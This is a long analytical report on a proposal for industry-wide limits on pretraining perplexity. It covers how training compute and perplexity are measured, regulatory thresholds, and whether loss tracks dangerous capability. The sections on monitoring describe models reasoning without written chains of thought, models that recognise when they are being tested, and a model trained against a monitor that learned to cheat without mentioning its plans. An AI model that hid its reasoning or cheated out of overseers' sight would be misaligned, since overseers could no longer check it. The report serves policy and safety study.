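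Pachocki bases his expectation of faster progress from 2027 on OpenAI's work in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems as an internal test. Soon after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared "one after another" in a single Slack thread, KIberblick reports. OpenAI researchers had thought about some of these problems for years. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could produce a similar run of discoveries as early as 2027. Each discovery could lower the loss of the next model, which might then make further discoveries.

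Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but a developer has to run an expensive experiment to find out whether a new training method works at scale. Even so, the reports about Codex suggest that AI has begun to help with pretraining. Pachocki doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up with such a run.

### The two requests

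Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reproduces the paragraph that contains both of Pachocki's requests.

The first is for shared standards. By the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, frontier developers should have jointly established norms for evaluating such models and red-teaming their safety cases, and common standards of transparency. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use. Red-teaming it means looking for flaws as an opponent would.

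Pachocki's second request is for the shared cap, or "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each limit would hold until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone", such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. An industry standard would specify the first limit and what developers had to achieve before exceeding it. Later limits would follow the same pattern.

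Pachocki mentioned 0.68 to 0.70 only in the first request, as a trigger, and did not say that the cap should be 0.70. The first request is also more urgent. "First used" appears to include use inside a company, which often comes before release, so the standards might have to be ready in early 2027.

The milestone concerns monitoring because a falling loss weakens the main monitoring method that developers now use. A chain-of-thought monitor checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and it works best when the model has to write its reasoning down to solve a hard problem. OpenAI reported on 10 November that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without written reasoning. It expects this kind of monitoring to become harder and thinks new methods will be necessary if pretraining is to go much further. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*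 (draganover, 2026) supports this with evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without written reasoning.

This is a better argument for a cap on loss than the one from unknown abilities. A rule-maker does not need to guess what a model at 0.70 could do if there is good reason to think its developer could no longer see what it was doing. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing or training them, which would make test results less reliable as monitoring gets harder. However, draganover notes that changes to a model's architecture can further increase its ability to work without written reasoning, so two models with the same loss might not be equally easy to monitor.

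### What the essay leaves open

Pachocki gave no value for the first cap, so anyone assessing the proposal has to supply one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) did so for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* considers a simple version in which no company trains a model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Pachocki also did not specify the "other measurements". In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether developers could continue all kinds of post-training under the cap. If they could, a company might keep a base model just above the limit and go on making it more capable through post-training.

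The essay also does not specify who would measure the loss or on what text. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 refers to OpenAI's private code, so other companies cannot tell whether their models fall within it. Davidmanheim warns that a simple comparison of loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit, because Anthropic's tokenizer uses more tokens per word. OpenAI employees Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference in tokenizers was not hard.

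Someone other than the developer would also have to verify the reported loss, because the developer holds the model and has a motive to report a loss above the limit. Pachocki named no outside body to do this. Larsen and colleagues would welcome a limit on pretraining if a reasonable third party adjudicated it. They envision auditors reading a company's training code and data to look for tricks that make a capable model score badly.

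The essay also sets no penalty for a company that crosses the limit. This matters more the longer a cap lasts, because the reward for cheating would grow. Researchers would continue to find better training methods that their companies could not use, and Larsen and colleagues argue that a company that broke the agreement could then very quickly catch up with where it would have been without the cap. Someone could also steal the unused methods.

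The condition for lifting the cap is vaguer than the cap. "The development of a successor" to chain-of-thought monitors could mean a published method, a working tool at one company, or a tool that outsiders have tried and failed to fool. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon find out, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Without an agreed test for this milestone, the cap could become permanent or end whenever the companies decided their monitoring was good enough.

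### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki acknowledges four problems with perplexity as a measure:

- Each laboratory measures loss on its own data, so the published values of different companies are not directly comparable.
- Perplexity does not show which tasks a model can do, and it is useful only to someone who accepts that a falling loss leads to new abilities.
- Perplexity misses advances made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning.
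- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about the first problem, because they think a third party could fairly easily build a shared data set for testing every company's models. They think the second and fourth mainly make it hard to decide when to start slowing down, and they would start now. That answer will not satisfy a legislator who has to justify a particular number. They take the third problem more seriously, because existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that does AI research better than people. That AI could then probably build even more capable ones despite the cap.

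### First reactions

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while and said it would be very wise for the field to agree on common limits. His statement supports an agreement but does not commit OpenAI to stopping at a given loss if its rivals do not. 苏 reports suspicions that OpenAI wanted shared limits to buy time. A cap would buy OpenAI time only if its rivals were closer to the limit, and outsiders could not judge this from one company's figures.

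Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve "in kind", but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan describes limits that each laboratory would adopt individually, which sounds looser than the industry standard that Pachocki asked for.

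Before Anthropic published its curve, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to release their scores. Mowshowitz argues in the newsletter that the trend in perplexity within one family of models matters most at first, so the scores need not be comparable between companies yet. That trend would be enough to show that a developer's pretraining had sped up. A common cap would require comparable scores, since a company will not agree to stop at a number that may be stricter for it than for a competitor.

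Ivanov's estimate for publicly available models also suggests how much a cap could achieve if companies agreed to one. If the estimate holds at the leading laboratories, progress under a cap would continue at a minimum of about half its present speed (95 per cent confidence interval for the minimum: 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov does not consider this a decisive objection, since progress would still be slower and half speed might even be right. Larsen and colleagues also favour the proposal, even in its present form, but they prefer other ways of slowing AI development and would like companies to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

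## How to count compute and measure perplexity comparably

Companies that share a limit need comparable measurements. Compute is simple to calculate, and most disagreements are about which computations to include. Perplexity is harder to compare because almost every step in measuring it affects the result, sometimes by more than the difference between two generations of models.

### Counting compute from the model

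The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. When a model reads a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training therefore costs about six operations per weight per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

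6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU threshold and well below the American ones.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters, meaning the weights that a token passes through. If the model above had 2 trillion parameters in total, using that figure would give 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place the model above California's threshold.

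D is the number of tokens processed, so text counts each time the developer trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trains a model with 2.6 billion parameters on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which comes to about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The formula also leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the training passages. The European Commission treats it as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the passage length, which is true of any large model. The 2020 scaling-laws paper it cites sets a much stricter condition, which compares passage length with the width of the model's layers. By that standard, the formula would probably undercount the compute of a model trained on passages of a million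 tokens, because the compute for attention would be negligible only if the model's layers were more than 83,000 numbers wide.

### Counting compute from the hardware

The second method starts from the machines:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second at most, and on average the developer gets 40 per cent of that:

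50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four figures. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and the share of peak speed they reach depends on the model and the software. At 30 per cent utilisation the same run comes to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50 per cent to 1.9 × 10^26. Some monitoring software reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be much higher than the share of peak speed it reaches, so using it as the utilisation figure would inflate the total.

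The European Commission, for example, estimated that a language model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It based this on 370,000 chip-hours, a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. The first formula gives the same total only if the developer used about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model on the Commission's list. Either utilisation was far below 50 per cent or the chip-hours included other work. A developer with records of both tokens and chip-hours should calculate the total both ways and explain any large gap.

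A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision. Many chips can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally, so a developer has to use the peak speed for the precision it trained with. SB 53's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" makes no distinction by precision either.

Providers in the EU may choose any method of estimating compute, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent and they document their assumptions. This margin matters mainly near a threshold. For example, a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A new trigger should specify whether it applies to the central estimate or the upper end of the margin.

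### What belongs in the total

Neither formula specifies which work to count. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should generally include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. California's total is also cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, but the law has no list of exclusions like the Commission's. New York and Illinois followed California's model, so their laws probably leave the same questions open.

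| Work | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, except for training a separate reward model | Counts |
| Generated training data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible | Not specified |
| Failed experiments | Do not count if only people learned from them | Not specified |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Does not count | Not specified |
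| Fine-tuning by another company | Makes that company a provider above one third of the original compute | Unclear |

**Reinforcement learning** uses compute in two stages. The model first writes many attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token. The developer then updates the weights using some or all of those attempts, which takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains on 1 trillion of them. Writing takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and updating takes 1.2 × 10^24. Together they add 18 per cent to the pretraining total. A developer that counted only the updates would miss more than half of the RL compute.

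The Commission's general rule appears to cover the attempts, because the model could not have learned without them. For models without systemic risk, however, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. A developer whose model is near 10^25 FLOP therefore has to count under the general rule to find out which class the model is in.

**Generating training data** can take a lot of compute. A model with 500 billion active parameters uses 10^25 FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens, which equals the EU threshold before any training on the new text begins. Even if the developer keeps only the best tenth, the European Commission counts the compute for all of it, because the developer had to generate all the samples to select the good ones. If the data are publicly accessible, none of the compute used to generate them counts, because such data may be indistinguishable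 from other public text. SB 53's list of activities does not mention data generation, so the same model could have a much lower total in California.

The EU total mostly excludes compute used in **failed runs**. The Commission leaves out exploratory research that leads to better training techniques, failed experiments in generating data, and tests such as red-teaming. It does not discuss a main run that crashes, but under its general rule, a developer that restarts from a saved copy of the weights would presumably count the compute used up to that copy and exclude any discarded work after it.

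The total therefore covers one model and is a poor guide to a company's research budget. According to 机器之心, McCandlish's statement about the Claude models also concerns single training runs. It does not include the compute Anthropic used for the experiments that made those runs efficient. Outsiders cannot convert it exactly into an EU total without a list of what Anthropic counted.

For **distillation**, the European Commission lists the larger model's training compute among the items that providers need not include in the smaller model's total. Technology's Legal Edge incorrectly includes it. The compute used to generate training text with the larger model probably still counts as data generation. If a model with 200 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them, generation and training together take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.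 This is a twentieth of the EU threshold, regardless of how much compute went into training the larger model. However, a developer that merges existing models, or starts from one, has to include the compute that produced the reused weights.

A company that **fine-tunes another company's model** becomes responsible for the result as a provider if it passes the EU's one-third line. It then has to document only its changes and the new training data, not the whole model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The line would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the first example above and about 5 × 10^25 for the second, so a company could use about five times the EU's systemic-risk threshold to modify the second model without becoming a provider.

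According to the California State Assembly, the state's vetoed SB 1047 would instead have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, however much compute the original had used. SB 53 sets no separate threshold for fine-tuning. The article *More on SB 53* criticises the law's requirement for a transparency report on every "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, because it is unclear whether this applies when an unaffiliated company makes the modification. On a strict reading of the cumulative total, a company that made a tiny change to someone else's frontier model could have all of the original model's compute counted as its own.

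### Measuring perplexity

Perplexity needs a tighter procedure, because a difference of 0.02 in loss can separate two models. An evaluator has to:

1. Choose the test text and check that the developer did not train on it.
2. Fix the formatting, including file names, headers and blank space.
3. Fix how much earlier text the model sees before each prediction.
4. Specify the checkpoint, meaning the saved copy of the weights to measure.
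5. Run the model and add up the penalties for all the tokens.
6. Divide by the number of bytes in the text, so that models with different tokenizers are on the same scale.

Perplexity depends heavily on the text used to measure it. Code is usually easier to predict than a novel because it follows strict rules and is very repetitive. A model also does better on text that resembles its training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with combinations of methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, and accepted noisier measurements. A shared perplexity limit faces the same problem, since competing laboratories also train on different data.

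Leakage makes a model look better than it is. If a model has memorised a twentieth of the test text and predicts it almost perfectly, a true loss of 0.80 is measured as 0.76. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff who explained that test text too similar to the training data also causes problems, because a change that only improves memorisation then looks like a gain in intelligence. They considered the company's internal codebase their best held-out text because they knew it was not on the internet. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on that codebase.

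Formatting can affect the measured loss. For example, many code files begin with the same licence notice, which a model can predict with almost no error. If such notices make up a tenth of the tokens and the measured loss is 0.90, removing them raises it to 1.00, even though the model is no worse.

Context length can matter even more. A model usually predicts later parts of a file better because it has more preceding text to use. Suppose its loss averages 1.2 over the first 1,000 tokens of a passage and 0.8 after that. An evaluator who splits the text into 2,000-token passages will measure an average loss of 1.00, while one who uses 10,000-token passages will measure 0.84. These figures are invented, but the difference is larger than OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

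A rule must specify which checkpoint to measure because pretraining does not always have a clean end. In the last part of a run, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which lowers the loss, and many also switch to better data. A checkpoint from before that phase would have a higher perplexity. Post-training can then make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A workable rule would require measuring the checkpoint from which post-training starts, and would define post-training precisely enough that two companies could not choose different starting points.

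### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Longer tokens raise the loss per token because each one holds more text. Lambert points out in notes on evaluating language models that a developer can reduce perplexity just by changing the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary (its list of tokens).

In this example, two models predict the same text equally well:

| | Loss per token | Perplexity | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
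|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 2.46 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 2.72 | 4.0 | 0.36 |

Model A appears better by 0.10, which is more than the 0.073 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under a cap at 0.95, only the company with model A would have to stop.

A byte is the unit of storage for text, and an ordinary English letter takes one. The conversion is:

Bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2)

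Dividing the loss by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, converts it into bits. Both models come to 0.36 bits per byte, so either could compress a one-megabyte file to about 45 kilobytes. The course notes *LLM Inference Engineer · Day 08* describe bits per byte as the usual choice in papers on scaling laws, because it does not depend on the tokenizer. In practice the tokenizer still has a small effect, because most words can be split into tokens in more than one way. Evaluators normally score only the standard split, which slightly understates how well the model predicts the text.

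Converting loss per token to bits per byte requires the average bytes per token measured on the test text itself, since a tokenizer designed for English prose may cut code into much shorter pieces. An outsider therefore cannot calculate bits per byte from OpenAI's published losses alone.

Bits per byte corrects only for differences between tokenizers. A model that has memorised the test still scores too well, and one that is given only short passages still scores too poorly. The score also depends on the language of the text. A common Chinese character takes three bytes in UTF-8, so a rule cannot apply the same limit to a Chinese test and an English one. The comparison is fair only if every model is tested on exactly the same text.

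### Doubts about OpenAI's series

OpenAI avoided several of these problems by using one fixed set of its own code, but three doubts remain. The first is whether OpenAI corrected for a change of tokenizer. Don't Worry About the Vase identifies the change as a move from cl100k, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, to o200k, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Their vocabularies have roughly 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, and if the new tokens hold 5 per cent more code on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.861 per old token. The improvement since GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.009.

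That would make the years before 2026 look less flat, but it could not explain the later acceleration. For the tokenizer alone to cause the fall from 0.888 to 0.761, OpenAI would have had to switch to tokens about 14 per cent shorter during 2026. That would make the model less efficient, because it would need more steps to write the same text.

The small size of the held-out set mainly affects close comparisons. If the penalty per token has a standard deviation of 2, a sample of 10,000 independent tokens gives a standard error of 0.02, and a million tokens give 0.002. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the real error would be larger, but scoring all the models on the same text cancels part of the error when comparing them. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 differ by only 0.002, which is too small to be meaningful. A small set may also come from a few projects that happen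 to suit one model.

Toby Ord's concern that heavier training on code could have exaggerated the recent fall is harder to dismiss with arithmetic. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one thing developers still adjust to improve results.

Ivanov's results are only a partial answer, because the strong correlation between kinds of text was found after averaging each kind over three data sets. The correlation was sometimes weaker for individual data sets, and OpenAI's series uses a single source. OpenAI could largely settle the question by scoring the same 13 models on recent prose.

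### Why Anthropic's curve cannot settle the comparison

Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of this curve and OpenAI's are comparable, because the units and data differ.

Even the shapes of two companies' loss curves need to be compared with care. If one company's tokens hold 10 per cent more text, its loss per token is about 10 per cent higher throughout, and a given improvement looks 10 per cent steeper. Test texts also differ in the lowest loss a model can reach, so the same progress can look steep on one text and gentle on another. The timing of a bend is more reliable. If both curves turned downwards in the same months, both companies' pretraining probably sped up then, but we couldn't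 tell from this which company had the stronger base model.

### What a common test set would need

Ivanov's comparison of publicly available models is a small working example of a shared test. It used nine data sets, three each of web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data, and normalised the loss to remove the effect of the tokenizer. The base model's loss and the release date together explained 90 per cent of the variation in the finished models' capability scores, although the models came from different developers and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Such comparisons are evidently of some use even when the models' training data differ.

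One large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not fit on the machine available for the exercise. Copyright prevented releasing the test text with the code, and anyone who collects the text again may get a slightly different version. An official evaluator would need enough hardware to run the largest models and permission to store and use the text for years.

A test set for regulation should be much larger than OpenAI's appears to be, and should include several kinds of text. The evaluator must then choose a weight for each kind, and the weights can change which company is closer to a limit. Suppose company A scores 0.30 bits per byte on code and 0.60 on prose, while company B scores 0.34 and 0.54. With equal weights, B has the lower average, at 0.44 against 0.45. If code makes up three quarters of the score, A has the lower average, at 0.375 against 0.39. The participants should agree on the weights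 before anyone sees the results, and the evaluator should report the score for each kind of text as well as the average.

The text also has to be new. Anything on the internet may enter the next model's training data, so the evaluator would have to keep the test set private or regularly collect fresh material. The set should exclude text written by AI models, since a model may predict text from its own model family unusually well. New text may be harder or easier to predict than the old, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. The evaluator can link them by scoring several older base models on both sets and adjusting for the difference, as statisticians do when they change the goods in a price index. Developers would have to keep their old base models to make this possible.

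Larsen and colleagues are probably right that a third party could build such a set without much difficulty. Converting Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 to that set would be harder, because those values apply only to OpenAI's code. OpenAI could score all its existing base models on both texts and match the losses on its own code to results on the common set. The lowest loss it has published is 0.732, so it would have to extrapolate to find the equivalent of Pachocki's range until it had trained a model that reached that range.

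## Which measure better tracks dangerous capability

Even if losses could be compared across models, loss would be a poor trigger if dangerous models did not tend to have lower losses than harmless ones. Ranking errors matter most because moving the threshold cannot correct them. If a measure ranks a weaker model above a stronger one, any threshold that covers the stronger model also covers the weaker one.

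Evaluators have tested directly for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and, to some extent, in biology and AI research. For many older models, the best available figures are general capability scores, so some comparisons below rely on those.

### Abilities that appear below a given loss

The best early evidence for loss came from Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They pretrained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, saved copies during training, and tested them on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Copies with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On four of the harder sets, which covered school mathematics and multiple-choice exams, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily.

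This result favours loss over compute. A small model can reach the same loss as a large one by training on much more text, and the two may need quite different amounts of compute. A compute threshold could therefore apply to only one of two equally capable models, while a loss threshold would apply to both or neither.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. Du and colleagues checked this with a score that gives partial credit, and the improvement still began at about the same loss. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested about 30 public models from many developers in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) and found a correlation of about −0.95 between the bits a model needed to encode new text and its average benchmark score, where −1 would be a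 perfect inverse relationship.

Later work was less encouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a smooth, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. An average over many benchmarks can therefore track loss closely even when a single dangerous skill does not. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) reported a case in which the ranking of two models reversed after fine-tuning. It compared two copies of a small open model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The second was the better base model, but after the same fine-tuning it scored more than 2 per cent worse on standard tests.

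The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to OpenAI's chart, because Du and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer. OpenAI also matches loss levels to abilities, and does so for much stronger models, but some of the boundaries rest on small differences in loss. The label "Useful programmer" is at 0.871, only 0.005 below GPT-4.5, which had come out a year earlier and did not qualify for the label.

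OpenAI's label for GPT-4 gives Pachocki's case more support. OpenAI credits GPT-4 with improving when it thinks before it answers, but the company released its first reasoning models 18 months later. If the ability was already latent in the base model, measuring that model could have provided a warning well before anyone learned to bring the ability out.

### The cyber tests of 2026

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published the most direct evidence for loss as the better measure, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI had hardened this one and had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while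 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed.

The conditions made the task easier for the models. The institute switched off their safeguards, a setup error gave them more initial access than intended, and nobody was defending the network. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI acknowledges that its ranges lack the active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts that an attacker would meet in a well-defended company.

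A second evaluator, Irregular, found a smaller gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out a complete attack and recover from mistakes.

| Model | Loss | AISI's hardest network | FrontierCyber, hard challenges | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
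| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Never succeeded | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | Every completed run | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Every completed run | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |

Neither of the models Irregular compared solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the most difficult on FrontierCyber. The scores roughly doubled from one model to the other, whereas AISI's result went from no success to complete success. One would expect that difference from a long attack in which every step has to work. If an attack has 20 steps, a model that succeeds at each one 80 per cent of the time completes the whole attack about 1 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it does so about 67 per cent of the time. A steady improvement at each step can therefore produce a sudden jump in completed attacks, so the AISI result does not mean that a loss of 0.80 is a special threshold.

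Still, the order of the models matches the order of their losses, and a trigger at 0.80 would have separated them perfectly on AISI's test. Outside that test, however, it would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of pretraining. A finished model differs from its predecessor in its base model, its RL, how long it reasons and often its harness. Hacking is well suited to RL because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. Loss probably fell and RL probably increased between July and November, and three models are too few to separate the effects of loss, RL and release date. To separate them, OpenAI would have to give two base models the same post-training and run the same attack with both.

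OpenAI's risk ratings show that a model's assessed risk can change a lot when its loss barely does. In February 2025 the company rated GPT-4.5 "Low" for cybersecurity. A year later it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first "High" model in that field, as a precaution. The two models' losses are 0.876 and 0.871. OpenAI rewrote its rating scale in between, but a loss difference of 0.005 hardly explains the change. GPT-6 Astra then became the first model at the "Critical" level, which Mathrubhumi describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance.

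### Reasoning that models do not write out

日本時事新聞 describes OpenAI's November finding that models with lower loss solve more problems without written reasoning. This supports using loss for a different reason, because the finding concerns how easily developers can monitor a model, which matters for every kind of danger.

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all the work while producing the few tokens of the answer. If it writes out its reasoning first, each extra token gives it more computation, and it can use what it has already worked out. A better base model gets more done per token, so it can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning.

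Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on models needing to reason in writing. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had trouble hiding their intentions when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning. However, models are becoming able to do harder tasks without it. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about three and a half minutes without written reasoning. That length had been doubling roughly every nine months.

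OpenAI cautioned that a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning is an imperfect measure of how easy it is to monitor. A model might be able to hide its reasoning but never do so. The reverse can also happen. When Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. Further training of this kind can make a model harder to monitor without changing its base model's loss.

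Despite these limits, loss works better as a trigger for rules about monitoring than for rules about misuse. A loss trigger picks up improvements to the base model but misses gains from teaching a model to reason at length. Much of the ability gained from such teaching depends on text that a monitor can read, while more of the ability gained from a better base model needs no such text. A monitoring rule can therefore reasonably give less weight to gains from reasoning. A misuse rule should not, because a person who wants help with an attack does not care whether the model writes its reasoning down.

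### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan's reply to OpenAI on 4 December contains the strongest evidence against using loss as the measure. Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists two more comparisons. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

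Anthropic adapted its index from the public Epoch Capabilities Index. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same results. This puts two models on one scale even if they were run on different benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the internal and public data share too few benchmarks for a direct comparison of the two indexes.

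An index that one company controls is a weak basis for judging a rival's proposal, but the public scores that exist are similar. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 and o3 a score of 147.1. On Epoch's scale, the best models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, so the 15-point difference between GPT-4o and o1 corresponds very roughly to two and a half years of that progress. With reasoning models, the top score has risen by 14 points a year.

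The four OpenAI models form six pairs. Loss ranks one pair correctly, since GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and a higher score than GPT-4o. It ranks two pairs incorrectly, because o1 and o3 both score higher than GPT-4.5 despite their higher losses. In the other three pairs, the losses differ by 0.002 or less, too little to rank the models, although the scores differ by 6.5 to 22 points.

RL happens after pretraining, so it doesn't lower the base model's loss, but it can change what users get. Suppose a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of 20. The developer rewards the successful attempts, and after training the model succeeds in 15 out of 20. The base model may already have had most of the necessary knowledge, but users would rarely have seen it before RL.

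Longer reasoning does not lower the loss either, as Pachocki acknowledges in a statement reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In a perplexity test, the model must assign probabilities to the next token of somebody else's text immediately, whereas in a test of mathematics or hacking it can generate ten thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers.

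Averaging the loss over all tokens also makes it hard to tell a new ability from a trivial improvement. Most tokens are fairly easy to guess, and only a few depend on real understanding. If those few make up 1 per cent of the test set, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer on each from 0.1 to 0.5, the average loss falls by 0.01 × ln 5, or about 0.016. Slightly better guesses about where programmers put their brackets could produce an equal fall. Small reductions are therefore worth taking seriously, but there is reason to doubt that any given one means a new ability.

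The trend over time supports the same conclusion as Kaplan's pairs. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed from 2023 to late 2025, but their capability scores started rising faster midway through that period. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement about doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning caused both accelerations, and doubts the common explanation that coding agents caused Anthropic's.

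That cause is plausible but hard to prove. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability, including METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. It found none in one of the four. RL, longer reasoning and reasoning models also arrived so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The exact split matters little to a regulator, because a loss trigger misses all three effects.

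### Confidence and accuracy

A lower perplexity can mislead even when neither of the two models being compared has had post-training. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues explain how in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a preprint from January 2026. The loss rewards a model both for being right and for being confident when it is right, so a model can have lower perplexity than another while being right less often.

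In an invented example, two models each predict the next token from two possibilities. Model A ranks the correct token first 90 per cent of the time and gives its top-ranked token a probability of 0.70. Model B ranks the correct token first only 85 per cent of the time but gives its top-ranked token a probability of 0.85.

Loss of A = −(0.90 × ln 0.70 + 0.10 × ln 0.30) ≈ 0.44

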